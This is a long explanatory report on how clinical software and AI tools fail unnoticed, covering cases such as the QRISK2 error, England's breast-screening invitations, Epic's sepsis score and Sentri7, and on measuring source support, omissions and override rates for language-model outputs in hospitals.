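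Calculating sensitivity from the hospital's own diagnoses would be misleading. If the only confirmed cases are among flagged patients, the tool appears to have found 120 out of 120 cases before the fault and 80 out of 80 after it, a sensitivity of 100% both times. Feng and colleagues point out that statisticians have long known this problem, called verification bias, from diagnostic tests whose results affect who gets a biopsy.

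In practice, some of the missed patients will come back with symptoms. If half of them eventually get a diagnosis, the apparent sensitivity falls from 75% (120 of 160 known cases) to 57% (80 of 140). The decline becomes visible only after those patients are ill enough to return, and both figures are still well above the true ones.

The hospital could also examine a random sample of unflagged patients. Among 1,000 of them, it would expect to find about 8 with the disease before the fault and about 12 after it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the change reliably, it would have to examine several thousand patients, nearly all of them healthy.

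The one visible change in the table is that the tool flags a third fewer patients. A hospital that counts its flags would notice the drop, but staff who have been complaining about too many alerts might take it as good news.

This problem is worst in screening and diagnosis, where a missed patient can feel well for years. By contrast, a hospital patient whose sepsis is missed by a tool will usually become visibly ill within hours or days, and staff will make the diagnosis without the tool.

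England's breast-screening programme shows how hard it can be to tell whom a system has left out. The programme uses software to select the women it invites, and a woman who isn't selected gets no letter. In May 2018 the health secretary told Parliament that a faulty algorithm had left an estimated 450,000 women aged 68 to 71 without their final invitation since 2009. The Independent Breast Screening Review (2018) found that this account was mostly wrong. Since the late 1980s the programme had invited women every three years according to their calendar year of birth. A woman screened in the year she turned 68 was not due another screening, and the software was following that design.

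The confusion came from a November 2013 specification which stated, apparently by mistake, that invitations should continue until a woman's 71st birthday, and nobody changed the software to match. In its internal review, Public Health England, the agency responsible for advising on screening, similarly blamed a mismatch between the definitions of age in the specification and in the computer systems.

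About 5,000 women really had missed an invitation. Staff had made errors in operating two complicated systems, and at some screening units appointments ran so far behind schedule that women passed the age limit before they were invited. The programme's main indicator, the share of eligible women aged 50 to 70 who had been screened in the past three years, didn't reveal the problem. Women between 70 and 71 were too small a part of the total to affect it, and its definition didn't specify whether "70" meant up to the 70th birthday or up to the day before the 71st.

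The false alarm also caused problems. The programme offered extra screening to around 122,000 women, most of whom had missed an invitation only under the definition in the 2013 document. If the only sign of a failure is that something did not happen, people need an exact statement of what should have happened to recognize the failure.

### One fault, many patients

A doctor who misreads a certain kind of X-ray affects only that doctor's patients, whereas the QRISK2 error affected 260,000 to 270,000 people, about 100 at each of 2,600 practices.

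The longer outcomes take to confirm, the more patients are missed before the failure shows up in the data. Suppose the hospital with the three clinics screens 10,000 patients a month and needs two months to confirm who had the disease. If it starts missing 40 more patients a month than it used to, it will have missed an extra 120 by the time it has all the outcomes from the first bad month, three months after the failure began.

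But central software also makes errors easier to repair. Once TPP corrected the codes, it could recalculate the scores and give practices lists of the patients to review. Nobody could do that for seven years of misjudgements by individual doctors. The review was still slow. NHS England's *Enhanced service specification (TPP) QRISK2 patient assessment programme* (2017) gave practices until the end of October 2017 to start any treatment patients were found to need, which was 18 months after TPP found the error.

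The same product can also perform very differently from one hospital to the next, as Epic's sepsis score did. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the first version as a formula with fixed weights. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside evaluations of that version found AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. The best-known evaluation, from 2021, found 0.63. Some of the spread may come from differences in scoring, because an evaluation can score each patient once, by the highest prediction of the stay, or score every prediction separately.

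A hospital with only the vendor's figure could not have known where in that range the score's accuracy fell for its patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* notes that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients. At some of them, accuracy may have been below the advertised level from the first day.

In November 2022, Epic released a second version that trains on each hospital's own data. The multicenter study tested it on 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92. That is a clear improvement, but the positive predictive value was low, alerts were frequent, and performance still varied widely between institutions. Local training should help the model fit the hospital, but it also makes a warning from another hospital less informative, because the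 two no longer run the same formula.

No one knows how many patients the first version harmed. The number can't be calculated from an AUROC, because nurses and doctors recognize many cases of sepsis without the score.

### Harm that a correction cannot undo

When treatment is urgent, even a quick correction comes too late for the patients already affected. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model* cites research associating each hour's delay in treating sepsis with a 4% increase in mortality, though patients treated later may have differed in other ways that explain part of the increase. Because a sepsis diagnosis takes days to confirm, checking a model's predictions against outcomes can only protect later patients.

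Other errors leave time for correction. A patient who should have started statins in 2012 can start in 2016, having lost four years of protection but not necessarily anything else. The MHRA (2016), the UK's regulator of medicines and medical devices, judged the overall risk from the QRISK2 error to be low. Geddes wrote that the old and new scores differed relatively little on average in tests, and that the main danger was to patients whom the error had put on the wrong side of a treatment threshold. TPP expected that doctors would need to see only a handful of patients again. Neither the regulator's statement nor the letter includes the number of people who had heart attacks or strokes when they should have been on treatment, and the correction would have come too late for those patients.

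The estimates for breast screening show how uncertain such counts are. Cancer Research UK's *450000 women missed out on breast screening appointments due to computer error* (2018) gave a best estimate that the failure had shortened the lives of 135 to 270 women, for 450,000 missed invitations. If harm were proportional to the number of women, 5,000 missed invitations would correspond to between one and three shortened lives. This calculation is rough because the 5,000 women may have differed from the rest, and the Independent Breast Screening Review notes a lack of evidence about the benefit of screening women over 70. In December 2018, Public Health England still had to assess, case by case, whether women who had since developed breast cancer had been harmed.

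### How these failures come to light

Silent failures are hard for patients to notice. Someone given the wrong drug may feel ill or notice that the tablet is wrong, but someone whose risk score was too low feels nothing unusual and may well not know that there was a score. Published accounts of the QRISK2 error, the breast-screening incident and the problems with Epic's score don't credit a patient with the discovery. Someone other than a patient also exposed a more recent failure at a hospital in Chattanooga.

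CBS News' *At a Tennessee hospital, a nurse stole fentanyl and AI missed it* describes a case at Erlanger Baroness hospital, which used Wolters Kluwer's AI software Sentri7 to compare the drugs staff took from cabinets with those they recorded as given or discarded. In March 2025, a nurse anesthetist began taking fentanyl left over from operations, once or twice a week at first and daily by June. Around June 30, colleagues in the surgery center saw him swaying on his feet with his eyes closed. After he failed a drug test, the hospital audited his records and found about five instances of missing drugs that Sentri7 had not flagged, along with other discrepancies that the state's nursing board says the software should have caught.

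The cause is in dispute. According to the board's order, the software was in an "initial learning phase". A Wolters Kluwer executive, who did not discuss Erlanger specifically, said Sentri7 has no such phase because it trains on 9 to 12 months of a new hospital's past data. One outside expert suspected user error. Another, a pharmacist at Johns Hopkins, said software of this kind works less well in operating rooms, where staff dispense and record drugs differently.

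An earlier study had given hospitals good reason to trust the product. In 2022, researchers ran it on two years of data from ten hospitals, and it identified all 22 nurses already known to have stolen drugs, faster than people had. The study's lead author worked for the company that then owned the software. Those 22 nurses had also all been caught already, so the result can't show how many undiscovered thieves the software would miss, just as a hospital that examines only flagged patients can't count the cases it missed.

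| Failure | Duration | Extent | Who noticed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 in SystmOne | 2009 to 2016 | 260,000 to 270,000 patients | The vendor | Overall risk judged low |
| Breast-screening invitations | 2009 to 2018, as announced | About 5,000 women | Officials checking data for another purpose | Not yet established in December 2018 |
| Epic sepsis score, version 1 | Unknown | Patients not counted | Outside researchers | Unknown |
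| Sentri7 at Erlanger | March to June 2025 | About five unflagged losses and other discrepancies | The nurse's colleagues | No patient injury reported |

Early warnings from users did not always lead to a fix. In March 2017 a breast-screening unit in the West Midlands noticed that the software used a woman's year of birth but not the month, and asked the supplier to change it. The supplier investigated and correctly concluded that the software was working as designed. The question came up again in December, when Public Health England requested data to check on nine units that it had withdrawn from a research trial.

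Pulse's *Practices blocked from using CV risk tool on IT system following errors* reports that, according to GP leaders, pop-up messages had warned doctors of possible inaccuracies in QRISK2 for some months before TPP disabled the calculator at the regulator's direction. TPP's first notice about the affected patients covered only scores since October 2015, but the company later said that some of the problems went back to 2009.

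Formal incident reports capture even less. US hospitals must report lost or stolen drugs to the Drug Enforcement Administration, but the reports don't have to mention any AI software involved. Hospitals also don't have to tell anyone when drug-monitoring software malfunctions. The Erlanger failure became public only because Tennessee routinely releases its disciplinary orders against nurses. Three specialists in preventing drug theft told KFF Health News, whose reporting CBS News published, that they had never seen such a failure documented publicly.

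Software that counts as a medical device falls under stricter rules. Its manufacturer must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration, but only after learning of them. Another doctor might find the disease months later in one of the 40 additional patients whom the hospital with the three clinics misses. To file a useful report, that doctor would have to know that a tool had scored the patient, suspect that the score was too low, and blame the tool for the delay rather than the ordinary difficulty of early diagnosis. A database of such reports will therefore contain far more crashes and obviously wrong outputs than silent failures, and the absence of reports about a product is weak evidence that it works.

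### Medicine without AI also fails unnoticed

Ordinary software caused or contributed to two of these four failures, and doctors missed diagnoses before they had computers. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the management of health screening* (2019) reports that between January and June 2018, 43,220 women in England did not receive a letter inviting them to cervical screening, and a further 4,508 did not receive their results. Of these women, 182 needed follow-up treatment. NHS England believed that a back-up process had reached them, but the auditors could not confirm this. A hospital manager in north-east England had spotted the problem. NHS England told the auditors that national performance data were unlikely to reveal omissions on this scale.

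Silent failure seems to be a general weakness of health care, and AI is only one source of it. A tool that fails silently may still be better than no tool. If doctors working alone would find 70 of the 200 patients with the disease, the tool was clearly worth having when it found 120, and it still helps slightly now that it finds 80.

That calculation assumes the doctors would otherwise do no better than before. If they still look for the disease in unflagged patients, they and the deteriorated tool together might find 110. If they have come to trust the tool and stopped looking, the hospital finds 80, and the people most likely to notice the problem are no longer checking. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what clinicians do with patients the tool doesn't flag.

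Software is in principle easier to monitor than a doctor's judgement, because a computer can record everything it does, but few people have tested how well such monitoring works in practice. Of the 78 sources in Naveed and colleagues' review that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, and only nine evaluate it in live use.

Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning similar clinics to work with or without a tool. In both groups, independent reviewers would examine a random sample of patients, flagged or not, and count the missed cases. They would also record how long each recurring error lasted before the clinic's own staff discovered it, since a tool could reduce the number of errors while making the remaining ones last longer. The study would have to run for years to test the tool outside the conditions it was built for, such as after the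 laboratory gets a new analyser, the patients change or the vendor releases an update.

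## Outputs without a source

Anyone with access to a patient's record can check within minutes whether a statement in a draft note has a source, while a hospital may wait weeks to learn whether a recommendation was correct. This makes sourcing one of the few properties of a language model's output that a hospital can measure without waiting for outcomes. A statement with a source can still be false, for example when the record wrongly lists a penicillin allergy and the note repeats it with a link to the entry.

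### Four kinds of unsourced output

Suppose a draft note states that a patient takes 5 mg of warfarin, a blood thinner, every day. The note may give no source, or it may link to a clinic letter that does not exist. It may link to a real letter in which a cardiologist considered warfarin and decided against it. The source may also match the note exactly but be a prescription that another doctor has since stopped, or belong to a different patient with the same surname.

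Some of these faults are much harder to catch than others. A clinician can see that a link is missing, and can discover an invented letter by clicking its link. To catch the misread letter, the clinician has to read it. The stopped prescription is harder still, because the link works and the text matches, so the clinician has to look for a newer entry that the note doesn't mention. *When fluency outpaces provenance* makes a similar point about health information from chatbots. A displayed citation often shows only that a source exists, and sometimes not even that, but the reader also needs to know whether the source supports the claim and applies to their situation.

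Real citations don't always fit neatly into one of these groups. In *Prompt matters*, reviewers checking chatbots' answers about Peyronie's disease found links that led to the wrong page, though that page contained the information.

*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that models often gave no sources unless the user asked for them. Invented sources are mainly a problem with models that cannot search. These models write references as they write other text, by picking likely words, so they can combine a plausible author, journal and year into a citation for an article that does not exist. Tools that use retrieval first search for relevant documents and add them to the question, so the model has real documents to cite.

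A risk score makes no statements, but its inputs can have the same faults.

| Fault | In a draft note | In a risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No source | The statement has no link | The screen shows the score and none of its inputs |
| Source does not exist | The link names a letter nobody wrote | An average stands in for a missing blood result, with no sign that nobody measured it |
| Source does not support the output | The letter advises against warfarin | The model reads the wrong blood pressure field |
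| Source is outdated or concerns another patient | The prescription has ended | The latest lactate result is 22 hours old |

Displaying the inputs and their ages would expose some of these faults. A doctor in Bern who saw "Risk 1%, last lactate 22 hours ago" instead of just "Risk 1%" would have had a reason to doubt BEACON's fading scores, even without knowing how the model weighs lactate. A screen can't show hundreds of inputs, but it could list the few that affect the score most, along with any that are missing or older than a set limit.

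### How to measure support

To measure how much of an output its sources support, a reviewer splits the text into statements that can each be true or false separately. For example, "The patient takes warfarin and had a stroke in 2021" becomes two statements. The reviewer then checks whether the passage cited for each statement supports it. The supported share is the number of supported statements divided by the total.

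Suppose a note contains 40 statements, of which 36 link to a passage that supports them, 2 link to a passage that doesn't, and 2 have no link. Link coverage, the share of statements with a link, is 38 out of 40, or 95%. The supported share is 36 out of 40, or 90%. A vendor could truthfully advertise that 95% of statements come with a source, although one statement in ten has no support the reader can find. If the note also leaves out the patient's penicillin allergy, neither percentage changes, because both count only the statements in the note.

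The share of statements counted as supported depends on which passages the reviewer accepts as support. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references*, introduced SourceCheckup, an automated method that compares every statement in an answer with every source in it and counts a statement as supported if at least one source supports it. They chose this rule because it was often hard to tell which source the model meant for which statement. Under this lenient rule, the 40-statement note would have a supported share of 100% if other passages cited in it happened to support the four faulty statements, but the clinician who followed the links for those four would still find no support.

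Other teams compare the text with the patient's whole record, ignoring links. This shows whether a statement has support somewhere in the record, but not whether a busy doctor could find that support.

### How reliable is the automatic checker?

Checking 40 statements by hand takes a long time, so most large studies use a second language model to do it. That model also makes mistakes, and they affect the results more than you would expect from its error rates.

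Suppose a tool writes 1,000 statements, and 40 of them (4%) lack support. A checker catches 32 of those (80%) but also wrongly flags 48 of the other 960 (5%). Only 32 of its 80 flags (40%) are correct. A hospital that counts every flag as an unsupported statement will put the unsupported share at 8%, twice the true figure.

If people have reviewed enough statements to estimate the checker's error rates, the hospital can correct for them:

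true unsupported share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Here that is (8% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 4%. The correction works only while those rates hold, and they may change when the vendor updates the checker's model.

A much larger share of the same checker's flags would be correct if the tool produced more unsupported statements. If 300 of the 1,000 statements lacked support, the checker would catch 240 of them and wrongly flag 35 others, so 87% of its flags would be correct. For the same reason, a clinical tool's positive predictive value depends on which patients the hospital screens.

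This may explain why two published tests of such checkers had very different results. Wu and colleagues had doctors review 110 statements by GPT-4 with web search that the checker had marked as unsupported, and the doctors agreed with the checker on 105 of them. Overall, the checker marked about 31% of that model's statements as unsupported.

In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues tested a checker on a tool that was wrong far less often. Scout, built by Duke University's health system, answers questions about a patient's record and links each claim to the passage it came from. The checker, GPT-4.1, split five of Scout's outputs into 187 claims and flagged 17. People reviewed all 187 and found that only 6 lacked support, and the checker had flagged all 6. In several of the false alarms, it had overlooked evidence in the record that Scout had cited correctly.

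Six of the 17 flags were real, or 35%, which is close to the invented example, though five outputs are a very small sample. Two of the six claims were correct and only lacked a proper citation. The rest included old information that newer documents contradicted and symptoms placed in the wrong category of a list. None of the 187 claims was entirely unrelated to the patient's record.

Doctors don't always agree on whether a source supports a statement. In a separate set of 284 pairs of statements and sources, three doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time on average, and Wu and colleagues' checker agreed with their majority verdict 88% of the time. A hospital should give little weight to a change of one percentage point, especially if different people did the reviews.

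### Citations in answers to medical questions

The main SourceCheckup results are from January 2024 and are now dated. Wu and colleagues took 1,200 web pages, 400 each from the Mayo Clinic's patient pages, the physicians' reference UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors questions. GPT-4 wrote a question based on each page, and five models answered it with sources.

| Model | Working links | Supported statements | Fully supported answers |
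|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude v2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search nearly eliminated broken links, but almost a third of the statements still had no support. One reason is that GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, even though it was instructed to include them. Many of the other models' broken links had probably never worked. When the team looked up samples of them in an internet archive, it found old copies for at most 6.5%.

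The share of fully supported answers also varied widely with the type of question. GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of the questions from Mayo Clinic pages but only about 30% of those from Reddit. A single page can often answer a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions were more open-ended and needed several sources. A hospital that tests a tool on textbook questions may therefore find a much higher share of supported answers than its doctors will get with their own questions.

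*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the study, tested seven models on 800 questions. In the best-known result, GPT-4o with web search left about 30% of statements unsupported, much like GPT-4 with web search a year earlier. Models have improved a great deal since, so these percentages are a poor guide to current tools, but a model can still retrieve the right document and then add something the document doesn't contain. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* therefore proposes checking each claim separately.

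### Summaries of patients' records

In *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center*, Shah, Ambers and colleagues (2026) measured how well sources supported an LLM's outputs in ordinary clinical use. Their hospital, Stanford, built ChatEHR, which lets doctors ask questions about a patient's record from within the record system. The team sampled 10% of conversations from the first 12 weeks after ChatEHR's general release in September 2025. The sample included 719 summaries.

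The checker cut each summary into pieces of 500 characters and searched the patient's record for up to 200 similar passages per piece. Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged whether those passages supported every relevant fact. It found an average of 2.33 unsupported claims per summary. Of these, 0.73 were hallucinations, which nothing in the retrieved passages supported, and 1.60 were inaccuracies, which contradicted the record. Half of the summaries had at most one unsupported claim.

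During the July 2025 pilot, the average had been 2.49. Reviewers of that month's errors mostly found events in the wrong order, mixed-up lab values or vital signs, actions attributed to the wrong person, and wrong inferences about the overall plan of care. Such errors are easy to miss because nearly every word in the sentence appears somewhere in the record.

The figure of 2.33 may be too high. Shah and colleagues don't report how often their checker was wrong. Their checker and Duke's both adapt a published method called VeriFact, though with different models as the judge, and most of the Duke checker's flags were false alarms. If the search misses the passage that supports a claim, the claim looks like a hallucination. The average also isn't a share of all statements, so it can't show whether a long summary with three unsupported claims is more reliable than a short one with two.

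The small decline since the pilot is also hard to interpret. Around 150 people used ChatEHR in the pilot and more than a thousand after the release, and the two groups may have asked for different things.

Scout's checker flagged fewer errors, 51 in 70 outputs, and found none in 47 of the outputs. But Duke's 70 tasks were prepared cases that physicians chose, while Stanford's doctors could ask for anything, so the two figures don't show that Scout is the better tool.

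*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of AI-written medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%. The studies differ in models and tasks, and can also differ in whether they measure errors per statement or per note. If a tool invents 1.47% of its statements and the errors are independent, about 45% of its 40-statement notes will contain at least one invention.

### AI scribes

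An AI scribe drafts a note from a recorded consultation, so the conversation is the source for most of what it writes. If the clinic deletes the recording, the only remaining source is the memory of the people who were in the room.

*Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* (Memon, Brand and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial at a hospital service on Australia's Gold Coast. Over 16 weeks, 100 clinicians used a scribe in 7,499 consultations. Of the 43 who answered a survey, 47% said they had seen hallucinations, including medications, drug allergies, blood pressures and smoking habits that nobody had mentioned. The data are from July to December 2024, so they describe an older generation of the software.

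The 47% is a share of staff, not of notes. Each clinician used the scribe in about 75 consultations on average. If only 1% of notes had contained hallucinations, a clinician with 75 notes who noticed every hallucination would have had a 53% chance of seeing at least one. The survey is therefore compatible with a rate of around 1% of notes, or a much higher rate if clinicians missed most of the hallucinations. Only about four respondents said hallucinations were frequent.

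Before the main trial, the team ran the scribe silently in five clinics, and a senior clinician compared 18 of its notes with transcripts of the consultations. The notes scored 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucination. They scored 4.67 for accuracy, slightly below the 4.83 of the doctors' own notes. The comparison was small and its only reviewer was part of the project, but it checked the notes against the transcripts, which the survey could not do.

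One doctor described reading a long passage in a draft note and not being sure the conversation had happened that way. "I'm just trusting what it wrote down," the doctor said, adding that checking it properly could take as long as writing the note.

### What the note leaves out

To find omissions, a reviewer has to start from the source instead of the note, list the facts the note should contain, and count how many are missing. If the list has 25 facts and only the allergy is absent, the omission rate is 4%. This takes more judgement than checking whether the source supports the note, because the reviewer has to decide which facts matter. A childhood appendectomy is relevant to a surgeon planning an abdominal operation but probably not to a dermatologist. Automatic checkers have trouble with this too, and Duke's sometimes flagged a missing fact that was irrelevant to the question.

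A tool can omit information because it never received it. Memon and colleagues found that doctors who treat chronic diseases often had to add to the scribe's drafts, because they rely on the patient's recorded history and don't discuss all of it aloud. In ChatEHR, the user selects the types of data and the period to load. A summary of the past year can therefore omit a serious drug reaction from three years ago, even though the record supports every sentence in the summary. ChatEHR's model is instructed to mention that an answer may lie outside the selected period, but this mainly helps a user who asks about the reaction.

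Linking statements to their sources doesn't solve the problem. epocrates, a medical news and reference service, describes a Stanford tool called MedAgentBrief that drafted hospital summaries overnight, checked them for hallucinations and linked each statement to its source note. Stanford University (2026), apparently writing about the same tool, reports that physicians still found some omissions when they gave feedback on 100 summaries.

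Omissions may well be more common than hallucinations. IdemLabs' *Activated Not Audited* (2026) reports that Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 AI scribe vendors approved for doctors in the province. Nine products hallucinated content, 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed, and 17 missed important details about mental health. These figures count products that made each error at least once, so they don't show how often each error occurs.

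Doctors also leave things out. In the 18 pairs of notes from the Gold Coast, the scribe's drafts scored 4.56 for thoroughness, compared with 3.94 for the doctors' own notes. In Duke's trial, physicians who didn't know how participants had done the work rated answers prepared with Scout 0.84 points more complete, on a scale from 0 to 10, than answers prepared from the record alone. This difference was independent of any links.

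A hospital that monitors only the supported share may reward the wrong behaviour, because a tool can raise its score by writing less or by copying sentences word for word. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a system would score perfectly if it only quoted its sources. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, an older study, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 visits and counted omissions as well as hallucinations. It found that different types of error may occur in different parts of a summary, so a reviewer who checks only one part could miss most errors of one type.

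### What a change in the supported share can reveal

Repeated measurements can show that something has broken, whereas a single one mostly describes the tool. If the search step stops returning documents, the model has to answer from its training, and its statements will lose their links or gain invented ones. If an update makes the model embellish more, the links remain but the sources support fewer of the statements. Other faults change neither the share of statements with real links nor the share supported by their sources.

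| What happened | Link coverage | Supported share |
|---|---|---|
| The search returns nothing and the model drops its links | Falls | Falls |
| The search returns the wrong passages | Steady | Falls |
| A new model version adds details of its own | Steady | Falls |
| The document library stops updating | Steady | Steady |
| The tool begins to leave out allergies | Steady | Steady |

A library that has stopped updating is perhaps the most troubling of these cases, because every answer matches its source but the source is out of date. A hospital can look for this by recording the dates of the documents the tool cites. If the tool never cites a guideline dated March or later, the library probably stopped updating then.

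The share can also fall when nothing is wrong with the tool. Doctors may have started asking harder questions, like those from Reddit, or the checker may have changed. To rule out the first explanation, the hospital can repeat a fixed set of questions. Stanford does this for its automated tasks, such as screening patients for a transfer. It reruns cases with known answers whenever the underlying model changes, and from time to time it extracts some of the same patients' data again to check whether retrieval still works.

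An unreliable checker makes changes look smaller than they are. With the error rates in the earlier example, if the true unsupported share doubles from 4% to 8%, the flagged share rises only from 8% to 11%. A manager who sees only the flagged share may not realize that the tool now makes twice as many unsupported statements.

### Whether citations help the reader

A link to a source lets a clinician check a statement, but it can also make them feel that they don't need to. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, an interview study with physicians in the United States and the Netherlands, doctors said that checking references gave them a sense of security. One used the search tool Perplexity because it shows its sources. That security is justified if the doctor reads the source, but if they only notice that a source is cited, or recognize a respected journal's name,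 the citation may make a wrong answer more persuasive.

Suppose a tool without source links writes 40 unsupported statements in every 1,000, and clinicians, who are wary of it, catch half of them by checking the record, so they miss 20. The vendor then adds retrieval and links, which reduces the unsupported statements to 20, but clinicians now trust the tool more and catch only 10% of them, so they miss 18. The rate of unsupported statements, which is the usual measure, has halved, but patients are hardly any safer because clinicians miss almost as many as before.

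Duke's trial provides some evidence that citations needn't have this effect. Twenty clinicians and other staff completed tasks about real patients, half with Scout and half with the record alone. With Scout they were about 38% faster, and the reviewing physicians rated their answers at least as accurate. But the participants were told to verify their work and knew they were in a study. They also rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout, so they may have been more cautious than they would be after a year of use. The trial also didn't test Scout without links, so it can't show what the links contributed.

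A more direct experiment would give clinicians answers that contain known errors and randomly include no links, links to passages that support the statements, or links to passages that don't. The researchers would record who opens the links and who accepts the errors. If clinicians accepted more errors with unsupportive links than with no links, the incorrect citations would be doing harm.

Hospitals can collect part of this evidence during normal use. Shah and colleagues warn that people may check less as they get used to AI-generated text, and recommend monitoring how often users open source documents. ChatEHR didn't yet have automatic citations when they wrote, although some users expected them and the team planned to add them. Clicks are an imperfect measure, since a doctor may open a document without reading it or already know what it contains. But if each note has 40 links and users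 open 2% of them, they check fewer than one statement per note that way, on average.

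## Low override rates

If a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and clinicians reject or change 50 of them, the override rate is 5%. Where the software records these responses, a hospital can calculate the rate the same day, without waiting for patients' outcomes. A low rate can mean that the tool is accurate, but it can also mean that clinicians are accepting its recommendations without reading them.

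Low disengagement counts in self-driving car tests pose a similar problem. California required companies to report how often the automated system disengaged during testing. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a low count doesn't show a car is safe. One also has to know how far the car drove, in what conditions, and whether fewer disengagements go with safer driving. To interpret an override rate, one has to know which recommendations the hospital counted and whether clinicians reject the incorrect ones.

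### What counts as an override

Suppose a sepsis tool raises 1,000 alerts. Clinicians confirm 650, dismiss 50 and never respond to the other 300. If the hospital counts only dismissals as overrides, the override rate is 5%. If it also excludes the unanswered alerts from the total, the rate is 50 out of 700, or about 7%. If it counts unanswered alerts as overrides, the rate is 35%.

Late responses are also hard to classify. The American Medical Association describes a study of sepsis alerts that compared patients whose alerts were confirmed within three hours with patients whose alerts were dismissed, confirmed later or never addressed. After adjusting for severity of illness, the study found that the patients with early confirmations had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner. A nurse who confirms an alert after five hours may have recognized the sepsis without it, but her response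 still counts as an acceptance in the override rate.

When AI drafts text, the override rate depends on how large an edit must be to count as an override. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real-world pilots used few of the AI-drafted replies, and nearly all the drafts needed edits before sending. If every edit counts, the override rate for such a tool is close to 100%, even if most edits only shorten the text. Some studies instead use edit distance, a measure of how much the clinician changed the draft. But changing "5 mg" to "0.5 mg" adds only two characters and may matter more than rewriting a paragraph. A doctor can also sign the draft unchanged and later correct the dose on the prescription, and the software may not link that correction to the draft.

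When a doctor signs an AI-drafted note without editing it, the draft enters the record. Advice about a plan the doctor has already written has no effect unless the doctor acts on it. An unedited document therefore indicates that the doctor accepted a draft, but often that the doctor rejected advice.

The override rate also covers only the flags that the tool displays. When one of the three clinics in the earlier example stopped sending blood results, the tool no longer flagged anyone there, so there were no flags from that clinic to dismiss. Because the flags at the other two clinics were as accurate as before, the override rate would probably have stayed the same even though the tool was missing more patients.

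### The same rate from two different tools

Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of wrong recommendations that clinicians override, and f the share of correct recommendations that they override. The override rate o is then

o = e·s + (1 − e)·f

The first term is the errors that clinicians catch and the second is the correct recommendations they reject, so two very different tools can have the same total.

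| Per 1,000 recommendations | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 40 (e = 4%) | 120 (e = 12%) |
| Wrong and overridden | 36 (s = 90%) | 36 (s = 30%) |
| Correct and overridden | 14 | 14 |
| All overrides | 50 (o = 5%) | 50 (o = 5%) |
| Wrong and accepted | 4 | 84 |

Clinicians accept 21 times as many errors from tool B as from tool A, but a manager who sees only the override rate can't tell the tools apart.

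If the hospital also knows the error rate e, it can calculate a minimum for the errors that clinicians accepted. Their share of all recommendations is e − e·s, where e·s is the share that clinicians caught. Each caught error is an override, so e·s is at most the override rate o, and the share of accepted errors is at least e − o. For tool B, the minimum is 12% − 5% = 7%, or 70 accepted errors per 1,000 recommendations. The true number is 84, because 14 of the 50 overrides rejected correct recommendations. For tool A, the result is negative, so it isn't useful. The hospital can calculate this minimum without knowing how attentive its clinicians are, but it needs an error rate from another source, such as a random audit.

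The formula also implies that, if s and f stay the same, each additional percentage point of errors raises the override rate by s − f points. That is about 0.9 points for tool A and 0.3 for tool B. If tool B's error rate rose from 12% to 18%, its override rate would rise only from 5% to 6.7%.

The signal can disappear if clinicians become less attentive as the tool's errors increase. Suppose tool A's error rate doubles to 8%, while the share of errors that clinicians catch halves to 45%. The override rate is almost unchanged at 4.9%, but accepted errors rise from 4 to 44 per 1,000.

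### Advice to clinicians in Kenya

To estimate these quantities, researchers have to judge both the recommendations and what clinicians did with them. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a study at Penda Health, a network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most clinicians there are clinical officers, non-physicians who diagnose and prescribe independently. They could click a button to have GPT-4o comment on their notes. The data are from July to September 2024, so they describe an older model.

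A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 consultations in which clinicians had used the button and found actively harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug. Clinicians kept the harmful advice out of the final notes in 48 of these cases (42%). In the other 67, it reached the notes, 25 times in full and 42 times in part. Follow-up reviews found no patient who came to harm as a result.

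The tool also removed some risks that were in the clinicians' own first notes, 67 of them fully and 51 partly. (The study's abstract describes all 118 as fully removed, but its detailed results give this breakdown.) The tool could have removed more, because in 362 consultations the model gave helpful guidance about a risk and the clinician did not act on it.

Clinicians left their notes unmodified in 917 consultations, or 62%. The model was commenting on existing notes, so this is closer to a high override rate than a low one. Clinicians made no change in 59% to 68% of the consultations without harmful advice, depending on how many of the 115 harmful cases are among the 917. They kept only 42% of the harmful advice out of their notes. The two figures measure slightly different things, since an unchanged note can also mean that the clinician and the model agreed. But if they are roughly right,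 s was smaller than f, and a worse model would have led to fewer overrides.

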